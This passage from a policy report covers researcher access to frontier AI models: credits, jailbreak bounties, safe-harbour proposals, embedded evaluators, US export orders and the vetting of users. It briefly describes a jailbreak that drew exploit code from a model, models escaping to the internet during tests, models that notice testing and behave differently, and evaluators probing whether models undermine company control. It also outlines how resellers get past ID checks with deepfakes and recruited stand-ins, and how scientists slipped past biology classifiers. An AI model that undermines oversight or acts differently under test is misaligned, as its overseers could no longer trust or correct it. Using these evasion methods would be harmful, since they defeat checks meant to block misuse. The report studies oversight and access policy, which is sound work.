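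The company also has a stake in the results. A bank's red team uses Claude to find flaws in the bank's software, whereas a safety researcher looks for flaws in Claude itself, and Anthropic controls the researcher's account. Anthropic may have a good reason to suspend that account, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason is a pretext.

### Credits, exemptions and bounties

| Route | What the researcher gets | Who selects | What the researcher may publish |
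|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research credits | $1,000 to spend on public models, with the usual safeguards | Anthropic, monthly | No special limits in the guidance |
| Anthropic policy exemption | A label on the account | Anthropic, at an employee's request | No terms in the guidance |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Free use of the newest model for attacks, and up to $35,000 | Anthropic | Only that they took part, unless Anthropic agrees to more |
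| OpenAI research credits | Up to $1,000 to spend on public models, with the usual rules | OpenAI, quarterly | No special limits in the guidance |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Up to $50,000 | OpenAI | Subject to a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI public safety bounty | Rewards for some flaws, but not for jailbreaks | OpenAI | No terms in the announcement |

Credits pay for requests but don't loosen any safeguards. In May 2026, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* told safety researchers that they were not exempt from the usage policy, and that the company would take its usual action if their prompts broke the rules too often. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It doesn't notify applicants it rejects or explain its decisions.

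The exemption is for researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee. The employee can start an internal approval process, and Anthropic then labels the account. This is the most useful route for someone who wants to test safeguards and publish the results, but a researcher who doesn't know anyone at the company can't ask for it.

OpenAI's credits last for 12 months and are for people at universities, research organisations and non-profits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks for the credits. Someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months. If OpenAI suspends researchers because of their tests, it sends them to the ordinary appeal process. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*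 (2026) describes a much larger scheme that gives 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free access, but it is meant for people who use the models in their own science. Google has also offered academics credits for the Gemini API.

Bug bounties give researchers permission to attack a safeguard. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed answers to a set of dangerous biology questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. In July, OpenAI announced a similar private programme in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

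OpenAI's public bounty covers flaws other than jailbreaks. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) lists as eligible hidden text that hijacks someone's AI agent at least half the time, and ways of evading an account ban. Google also excluded jailbreaks from the bounty it launched for its AI products in October 2025, which offered rewards of up to $30,000. It asked people to report jailbreaks through the feedback button.

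Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense while it still works, especially in biology. Secrecy is harder to justify after a fix, because it keeps the public from finding out how often the safeguards fail or how serious the failures are. Bounties also pay only for successful jailbreaks, so a researcher who spends a month establishing that a safeguard holds earns nothing for a useful finding.

Suppose a doctoral student in Nairobi wants to test whether Claude's biology safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English. Credits would pay for the tests, but the tests could get her account suspended. The bounty would let her attack the safeguards, but she would need Anthropic's consent to put the results in her thesis. Her best option is probably to find a supervisor or co-author who already works with someone at Anthropic and can ask for an exemption. Otherwise, she could study an open-weight model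 on her university's computers, where no company can suspend her, but the results wouldn't show how Claude behaves in Swahili.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect the researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts.

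"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but omits most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper and had reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Buying new subscriptions after suspensions soon costs hundreds of dollars, and the company may also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

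Other researchers had become cautious. Some waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a kind of test, chose tamer subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many also had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risks had put off entirely, so it can't show how common the problem was.

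Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers under the main US anti-hacking law or the copyright rules against bypassing technical protections. In return, the researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues considered it especially important that the company not have sole discretion to decide who has acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time. They also wanted governments to issue guidelines, because a company can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

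The technical safe harbour could work in two ways:

- **Review before the research.** A university or non-profit would approve researchers and give them access through its own API keys. It would be responsible for any misuse.
- **Review after a suspension.** The company would run a transparent appeal process, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of people it had penalised for good-faith research. It would also answer applications for access by a deadline and give reasons.

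One objection is that criminals would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not who they said they were. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can look at everything that happened. It is less convincing for decisions about account access, because the company has to decide whether to step in while the tests are still going on, and a dangerous output can't be taken back. That risk is small in a study of bias or copyright. The case for approving people in advance is much stronger for research on biological weapons, although some universities may refuse to accept responsibility for misuse.

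### Which parts companies have adopted

OpenAI made the first change before the proposal was published. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, from AI as Normal Technology, reported that the company read an early draft and extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found it unclear which activities the new wording covered.

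More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. But Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found in a later policy brief that leading companies' terms still prohibited outside safety research and that few companies offered concrete protection.

Companies have adopted even less of the technical part. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 guidance on credits, researchers must still follow the ordinary rules, and neither company offers them a separate appeal or an independent reviewer. Anthropic's bounty comes closest because it lets people attack a model, but it covers only one subject and requires a non-disclosure agreement.

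Later work has focused on how to report flaws. In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reports. They also asked companies to accept reports about more than security flaws, and they wanted a shared system for sending each report to every company it might concern, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

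In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), the company that runs Anthropic's bounty, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt. It builds on the US Department of Justice's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research, as CyberScoop explained. Researchers may lose protection under HackerOne's text if they demand payment before revealing what they found, or copy a system to build a competitor. An organisation that adopts the text can give permission only for its own systems, so a researcher who tests a hospital's chatbot may also need permission from the company whose model the chatbot uses. It is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has adopted the standard.

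### How much outside evaluators can see

AI companies also invite a few organisations to test models, often before release. These evaluators get more access than ordinary researchers, but the company decides how much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that they rarely, if ever, received training data, access to a model's internal workings or even basic documentation. Government institutes in the US and UK had deeper access, as did the non-profits METR and Apollo Research in some pilot projects. The study also noted that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, although Google did name several, including UK AISI and Apollo, when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025.

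Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed public evaluation reports and proposed three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information from the company | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with little risk |
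| 2 | Also see some internal signals and train the model on their own data | Substantial | A large improvement in abilities |
| 3 | Examine and change its internal workings, and test its safety classifiers directly | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

The main danger of limited access is a false negative, when evaluators miss an ability the model has. If a model with its normal safeguards declines to explain how to attack a power station, evaluators can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is only refusing. They could find out by testing a version without refusal training. With access to internal signals, they can also estimate how likely the model is to give a dangerous answer, even if none appeared in their sample.

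Outside evaluators also need enough time with a model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly a quarter of that. In a week, they can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. However, a longer period takes up the company's staff and can delay the release, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

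Deeper access can also cause accidents. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests that outside evaluators, including UK AISI, ran with reduced safeguards. An evaluator that asks for fewer safeguards therefore needs a secure place to run the tests.

Even thorough tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The paper argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, which began much earlier in development. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

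### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. A group of experts, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, responded with a letter setting out conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

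In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The next month, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to accept METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it.

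In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce that differ in their tasks and terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

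Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this was much less than OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, so an employee with a serious concern might well stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

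In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but concluded that OpenAI had not kept its promise. However, the arrangement is more credible because its terms let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can take into account what Apollo wasn't allowed to see.

### Who should choose the researchers?

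In nearly all of these arrangements, the company chooses which researchers get access. An independent body, such as a group of universities, or a public authority could choose instead.

| Selector | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Potentially the fastest, though researchers may wait months for credits | Knows its own models and the latest attacks | Severe, because it chooses who will judge it |
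| Independent body | Slow to set up, but members can then share the work | Good at judging research, weaker on secret threats | Low if the company neither picks nor pays it |
| Public authority | Often slow | Strong where it has a specialist institute | No sales to protect, but political interests and sometimes its own use of the models |

The company's conflict of interest can affect whom it selects even when its staff act in good faith. If they have time for ten applicants out of a thousand, they will naturally prefer people whose work they know, and those people have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI chose four respected assessors, which shows that a company can choose well, but OpenAI also wrote the terms on which they work.

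Independent selection has worked elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues point to a project in which the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for research on Meta's user data. The main weakness of independent selection, they note, is that a company could agree to work with only a few friendly institutions. A body that the company can't choose or dismiss would avoid this.

A public authority is less useful if it needs developers' permission to test their models. UK AISI has some of the most experienced evaluators in the world, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were not going to let it test their new models in September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. EU law takes a stronger approach in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, under which national regulators vet researchers, and very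 large platforms and search engines must give approved researchers data on risks to society. Now that ChatGPT is a designated search engine, this duty will apply to OpenAI too, at least for the search function. But the duty only covers data, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI from suspending a researcher who tried to jailbreak the model.

Who should decide on access depends on how dangerous the research is. An independent body could quickly approve a study of bias, privacy or refusals in Swahili, since a mistake would do little harm. A public institute with security clearance and specialists in the field should decide on tests that might produce a usable weapon. In both cases, the company should be able to object to an applicant on security grounds, but it should have to give its reasons to the deciding body.

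## When a government decides who gets access

In June 2026, the US government began to influence which customers could use the newest American AI models. It first did so through an export order against Anthropic. Since then, it has worked mainly through confidential arrangements with AI companies, so a customer who is denied access may not know whether the company or the government decided.

### The executive order of 2 June

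Officials had been worried about Mythos's hacking abilities since Anthropic unveiled the model in April. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a non-profit that is suing for records about the policy, describes the order's main provisions. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same period, they had to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before anyone else.

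The framework would also give "trusted partners" access to the model before the general public. Their purpose, as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of AI models.

### The export order against Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. The letter required Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. The company couldn't check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

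Export rules can apply inside the US because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

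The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company orally that they were worried about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported a broader fear in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

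Anthropic repeated the Amazon test and found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

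On the public evidence, the jailbreak was a weak reason to withdraw two models worldwide. Officials may have had intelligence that made it look more serious, but they gave no reasons outsiders could check.

### From approved customers to a general release

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* cites a Semafor report that access went to about 100 American companies, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days, although it was the version with stronger safeguards.

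OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day to about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes the company saying such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the administration was "deciding company by company" who got access. Some of Trump's allies were uneasy too. His former AI adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic for alarming officials, but warned that restrictions would undercut the president's pro-innovation strategy.

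Commerce withdrew the export controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and report security risks, work with officials on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests, so settling the dispute disrupted some ordinary programmers' work.

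Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A week later, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The export controls ended after 18 days, but officials continued to select early users of new models.

### The trusted-partner list

The administration finished its framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Companies wanted to join anyway, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

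| | What is public | What is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Rough numbers and types of organisation for the two June releases | The official list of names |
| Decision-makers | The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Commerce have sent approvals to AI companies | Who makes the final choice, and who advises |
| Criteria | The general aims in the executive order | The standard an applicant must meet |
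| Appeals | No known procedure | Whether the framework provides one |

Anthropic named its Project Glasswing partners in April, and some of them are likely members. But Anthropic chose them before the executive order existed, so their names don't show whom officials later approved.

Most of what is known about the selection process comes from a dispute over records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy requested them in August and sued ONCD and three other agencies on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few important documents. On 30 October, ONCD refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's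 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

The government still had to provide an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages date from 25 June, the day before both limited releases, to 17 September. The government wants to keep the partners' names secret partly because they come from confidential customer lists that the companies submitted.

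This suggests that an AI company proposes customers and officials decide which ones to clear. It also helps settle whether officials approved OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could have meant that officials received a list without approving it. The index is better evidence of approval, although it doesn't show how often officials remove a name.

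The government's reasons for secrecy are hard to reconcile. In August, a White House official defended the decision not to publish the seven-page framework by saying that unclassified material doesn't have to be broadcast to everyone. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption that covers only classified information. Officials may have classified the document since then, but they have not explained the change.

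Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. It is still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether developers can share models with foreign governments. Developers can refuse to take part, but since June they have known that Commerce can make them withdraw a model within hours. That makes "licensing" a fair description of the pressure on them, although applicants in an ordinary licensing system would also know what they have to prove.

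### Official review inside company programmes

Officials also help review applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier and worked with the company on its biology programme. These Anthropic-run programmes are easier to deal with than the trusted-partner list, because an organisation knows it has applied and can expect an answer from the company.

It is unclear whether officials can veto an application for Specialized Access or only give advice. An applicant that Anthropic refuses may spend weeks improving its paperwork when the obstacle is a government objection that better paperwork can't remove. The applicant should ask Anthropic whether the refusal was due to the evidence in the application, company policy or an official objection. Even a short answer would show whether reapplying is worthwhile.

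Foreign applicants also have to consider that US officials might see what they write in their applications. A Danish company that tests power grids, for example, would have to describe work that the lower tiers don't allow. It should leave out the names of its clients and the weaknesses it has already found, and ask its clients' permission before it applies.

Government officials may know more than an AI company about attempts to acquire dangerous pathogens. But it isn't clear whether they review individual laboratories or only helped design the rules, so Anthropic's approval of a university doesn't necessarily mean the government has vetted it too.

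### What a refused applicant can do

| Step | Who can take it | What it could achieve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the AI company to propose it again | Its customers | Access | No public criteria to meet |
| Appeal within the Commerce Department | People directly harmed by a BIS decision | A changed or withdrawn decision | A 45-day deadline, and the decision normally stays in force during the appeal |
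| Complain to a member of Congress | Mainly US companies and residents | An official inquiry | Congress members can't grant access themselves |
| Request records | Anyone, including foreign nationals | Evidence of who decided and why | Broad exemptions for security and business secrets |
| Sue | Someone with a concrete injury | An order to reconsider | Limited review and long delays |

Suppose a company in Ohio that protects water utilities learns that a competitor has early access to a new model. The company should first ask its AI supplier whether it was on the customer list sent to ONCD. If it wasn't, the supplier made the decision and may agree to include the company next time. If officials rejected the company, the supplier may not be free to say so, but the company can still ask to be proposed again with better evidence of its work for utilities.

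The company could also make a narrow request under the Freedom of Information Act:

> Please send us any record since 1 June 2026 that names Lakeline Security LLC as a candidate for early access to an AI model, and any record of the reasons for the decision. We consent to the release of our own name and do not seek the names of other companies. If you withhold part of a record, please send us the rest.

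By asking only about itself, the company avoids the government's objection that the lists would reveal other customers. ONCD could still cite national security, or refuse to say whether it holds any such record. Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks to be refused, and new models may come out sooner.

A researcher in São Paulo has fewer options. The nationality ban ended in June, and she can use Fable or apply for the ordinary cybersecurity tiers, but she would probably need a job at an approved organisation to work with an unreleased model. The June clearance for Mythos 5 reportedly covered foreign employees of approved companies, but later clearances may not. The organisation should get written confirmation from the AI company that she is covered before giving her a login.

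Organisations can also prepare for another sudden order. Greenberg Traurig advises them to find every internal tool that calls a frontier model, including tools that foreign employees use indirectly. A firm might remove a restricted model from its chat app but forget that a code review system still sends the model requests from an office in Bangalore. Firms should also test a substitute model in advance.

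### How far courts can review the decisions

Americans usually challenge an arbitrary decision by a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. Donohue (2026) notes in *The National Security Administrative State* that the law has exceptions for military authority and foreign affairs. The Export Control Reform Act goes further and exempts actions taken under it from the ordinary review provisions, so a plaintiff can't win by showing that Commerce misread the Amazon report or overreacted to it.

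A court can still consider whether Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but these claims are hard to win. In 2022, a federal appeals court refused to order Commerce to remove a Chinese textile company from a blacklist early. The company needed to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the law, and the court found that the company probably couldn't.

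The order against Anthropic may have been more vulnerable. An essay on Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether Commerce could treat access to the models as an export. Foreign users of Claude receive answers, but not the model itself. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop another controlled item. But according to the essay, Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the models and didn't mention particular answers or controlled items. BIS has also said that having potential access to technology doesn't count as receiving it.

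No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June, claiming "existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It accused the government of exceeding its authority under three statutes, including the export control act (MLex, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future orders could also go unreviewed if officials withdraw them before a judge rules.

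Secret evidence would make a longer case harder for the plaintiff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action*, the government can show classified material to the judge alone, so the plaintiff might lose because of a document its lawyers never saw.

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon is more encouraging for plaintiffs. After the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic sued, alleging that the government had punished it for its views, denied it due process and breached the Administrative Procedure Act, as Lawfare explains. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures. Mondaq's *The Orwell Card* quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that a company's disagreement with the government made it a potential saboteur. Judges will therefore examine a security claim when the law allows ordinary review, but the ruling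 doesn't remove the exemption for export controls.

If officials draw up the trusted-partner list without using export law, that law's exemption may not apply. A Just Security article argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. But the framework is officially voluntary, so the government could reply that the AI company made the final decision. A judge would also struggle to find that officials had misapplied their criteria if the court had no criteria to examine.

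Constitutional claims may help an AI company more than its customers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free speech protections. An excluded US customer could allege discrimination or retaliation if it had evidence. The researcher in São Paulo probably couldn't, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

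### Britain and the European Union

Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have a comparable list of approved customers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but doesn't choose who may buy them. American decisions can still affect British companies. When US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore access for its international partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are moving out of open politics.

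The EU's AI Act regulates the developer. The European Commission can test a general-purpose model, ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company if it refuses. A restriction or withdrawal could affect customers as much as the American order did, but the Commission's powers are set out in public law and the developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Act doesn't give European security teams any right to early access.

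### For and against official selection

Officials can know things about an applicant that an AI company can't find out. An identity check may confirm that a testing firm has a registered office and qualified staff, while an intelligence service knows that a hostile government secretly controls it. Officials may also know which water or power systems are most exposed and could recommend defenders that the company has never heard of.

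A government also has a better claim than a private company to decide what risks the public should bear. Anthropic accepts this in principle. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and it said the June order did not meet that standard. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

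A government's public authority is a weaker justification for its access decisions when the list of approved users is secret. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't easily detect it if it did. The Pentagon dispute adds to the suspicion that access decisions could be political. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the June order reflected a safety concern or hostility to Anthropic.

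Excluding foreigners can also weaken security. Hospitals in Canada and Ohio may run the same software, so keeping a good bug-finding model from Canadian defenders can leave American patients exposed too. Attackers abroad can still use open models, which the White House left outside its framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The article quotes a consultant as saying that the framework was never the right tool for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Restricting a much more capable American model could still slow those attackers down, but the argument for restricting a model is weak when freely available models can do the same thing, as in Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique.

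Government involvement is easiest to justify when officials have specific information that an applicant is dangerous. They have no similar advantage in choosing between two honest security firms, where there is the most room for favouritism. Officials could limit themselves to security objections and record a reason for every name they remove from a company's list. A judge or congressional committee with clearance could then check those reasons without making them public.

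## How well vetting keeps misusers out

Vetting by a company or a government can only stop misusers who apply. It doesn't stop people who steal an approved member's login or download a comparable open-weight model instead. Reviewers can check an applicant's identity, employer and past work, but they have to guess what the applicant will do later.

| How a misuser gets help | What vetting can do | Main other defence |
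|---|---|---|
| Passes the check with a false identity | A lot, if reviewers look beyond the identity document | Tracing new accounts to people already banned |
| Misuses their own approved access | Little | Narrow access and monitoring |
| Steals or buys a member's credentials | Almost nothing | Short-lived credentials, controlled devices |
| Uses an unrestricted model instead | Nothing | Fixing weaknesses before such models catch up |

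Most of the public evidence concerns ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nearly all used generally available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is mildly encouraging for the access programmes, but few people could use Mythos in that period, and the company can't count misuse it didn't detect.

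### False identities

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how sellers of unauthorised access get past such checks. Some use AI-generated documents and deepfakes, while others send agents to poorer countries to recruit real people to complete the check. Qian's account relies partly on informal conversations, but she also cites the black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to prove they are human. Sellers there offered scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

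A recruited stand-in is hard to detect because the face and passport belong to the same person, and the check can't establish who will use the account afterwards. Criminals can also take over sessions that other people have verified. Anthropic found a group that did this by tricking people into verifying themselves on imitation websites.

Bans don't always keep misusers out either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

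None of these cases shows a false identity passing the review for a trusted access programme. A stand-in with a passport would find it difficult to get Red Team Access because they wouldn't have a CVE credit, a registered testing firm or a client who will vouch for their work. Defense Access is more exposed because individuals need only pass an identity check and describe their work.

Anthropic now asks for identification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. It also tries to trace fraudulent accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. But the checks are selective, and Qian wrote that she could still use Claude from mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering one.

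Okta, which sells login security, recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up. It had not seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, but it acknowledges that they wouldn't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

### Members who misuse their own access

The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model involved an insider. A small group began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was hosted. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later.

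Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It said it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, and it doesn't seem to have published the outcome. If the report is accurate, careful vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented the access, because it came through a supplier. Companies therefore need to apply their access rules to contractors and evaluators as strictly as to customers.

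There seems to be no public case of an approved member of Anthropic's or OpenAI's cybersecurity programme using it for an attack. But a good professional record doesn't rule out misuse. Anthropic investigated an attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attacker claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If so, the attacker could have shown the same kind of record that helps honest bug hunters get approved.

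Reviewers can't predict how a member will behave, so a company also needs to limit members' access and monitor their use. These measures help even if the reviewers have misjudged someone.

### Scientists whose aims remain unknown

A genuine scientific career is weak evidence of a user's purpose. Anthropic's five biology cases all involved working scientists who had evaded the company's controls, and Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

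In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The researchers wanted to do dual-use research on changes that could help the virus spread and escape immunity. The application suggested that civilians would do the work, though at a military research institute.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. A reseller's customer spent about an hour using Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed this because the project focused on weakening a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, largely with stated medical aims, and the classifier allowed most of those requests too.

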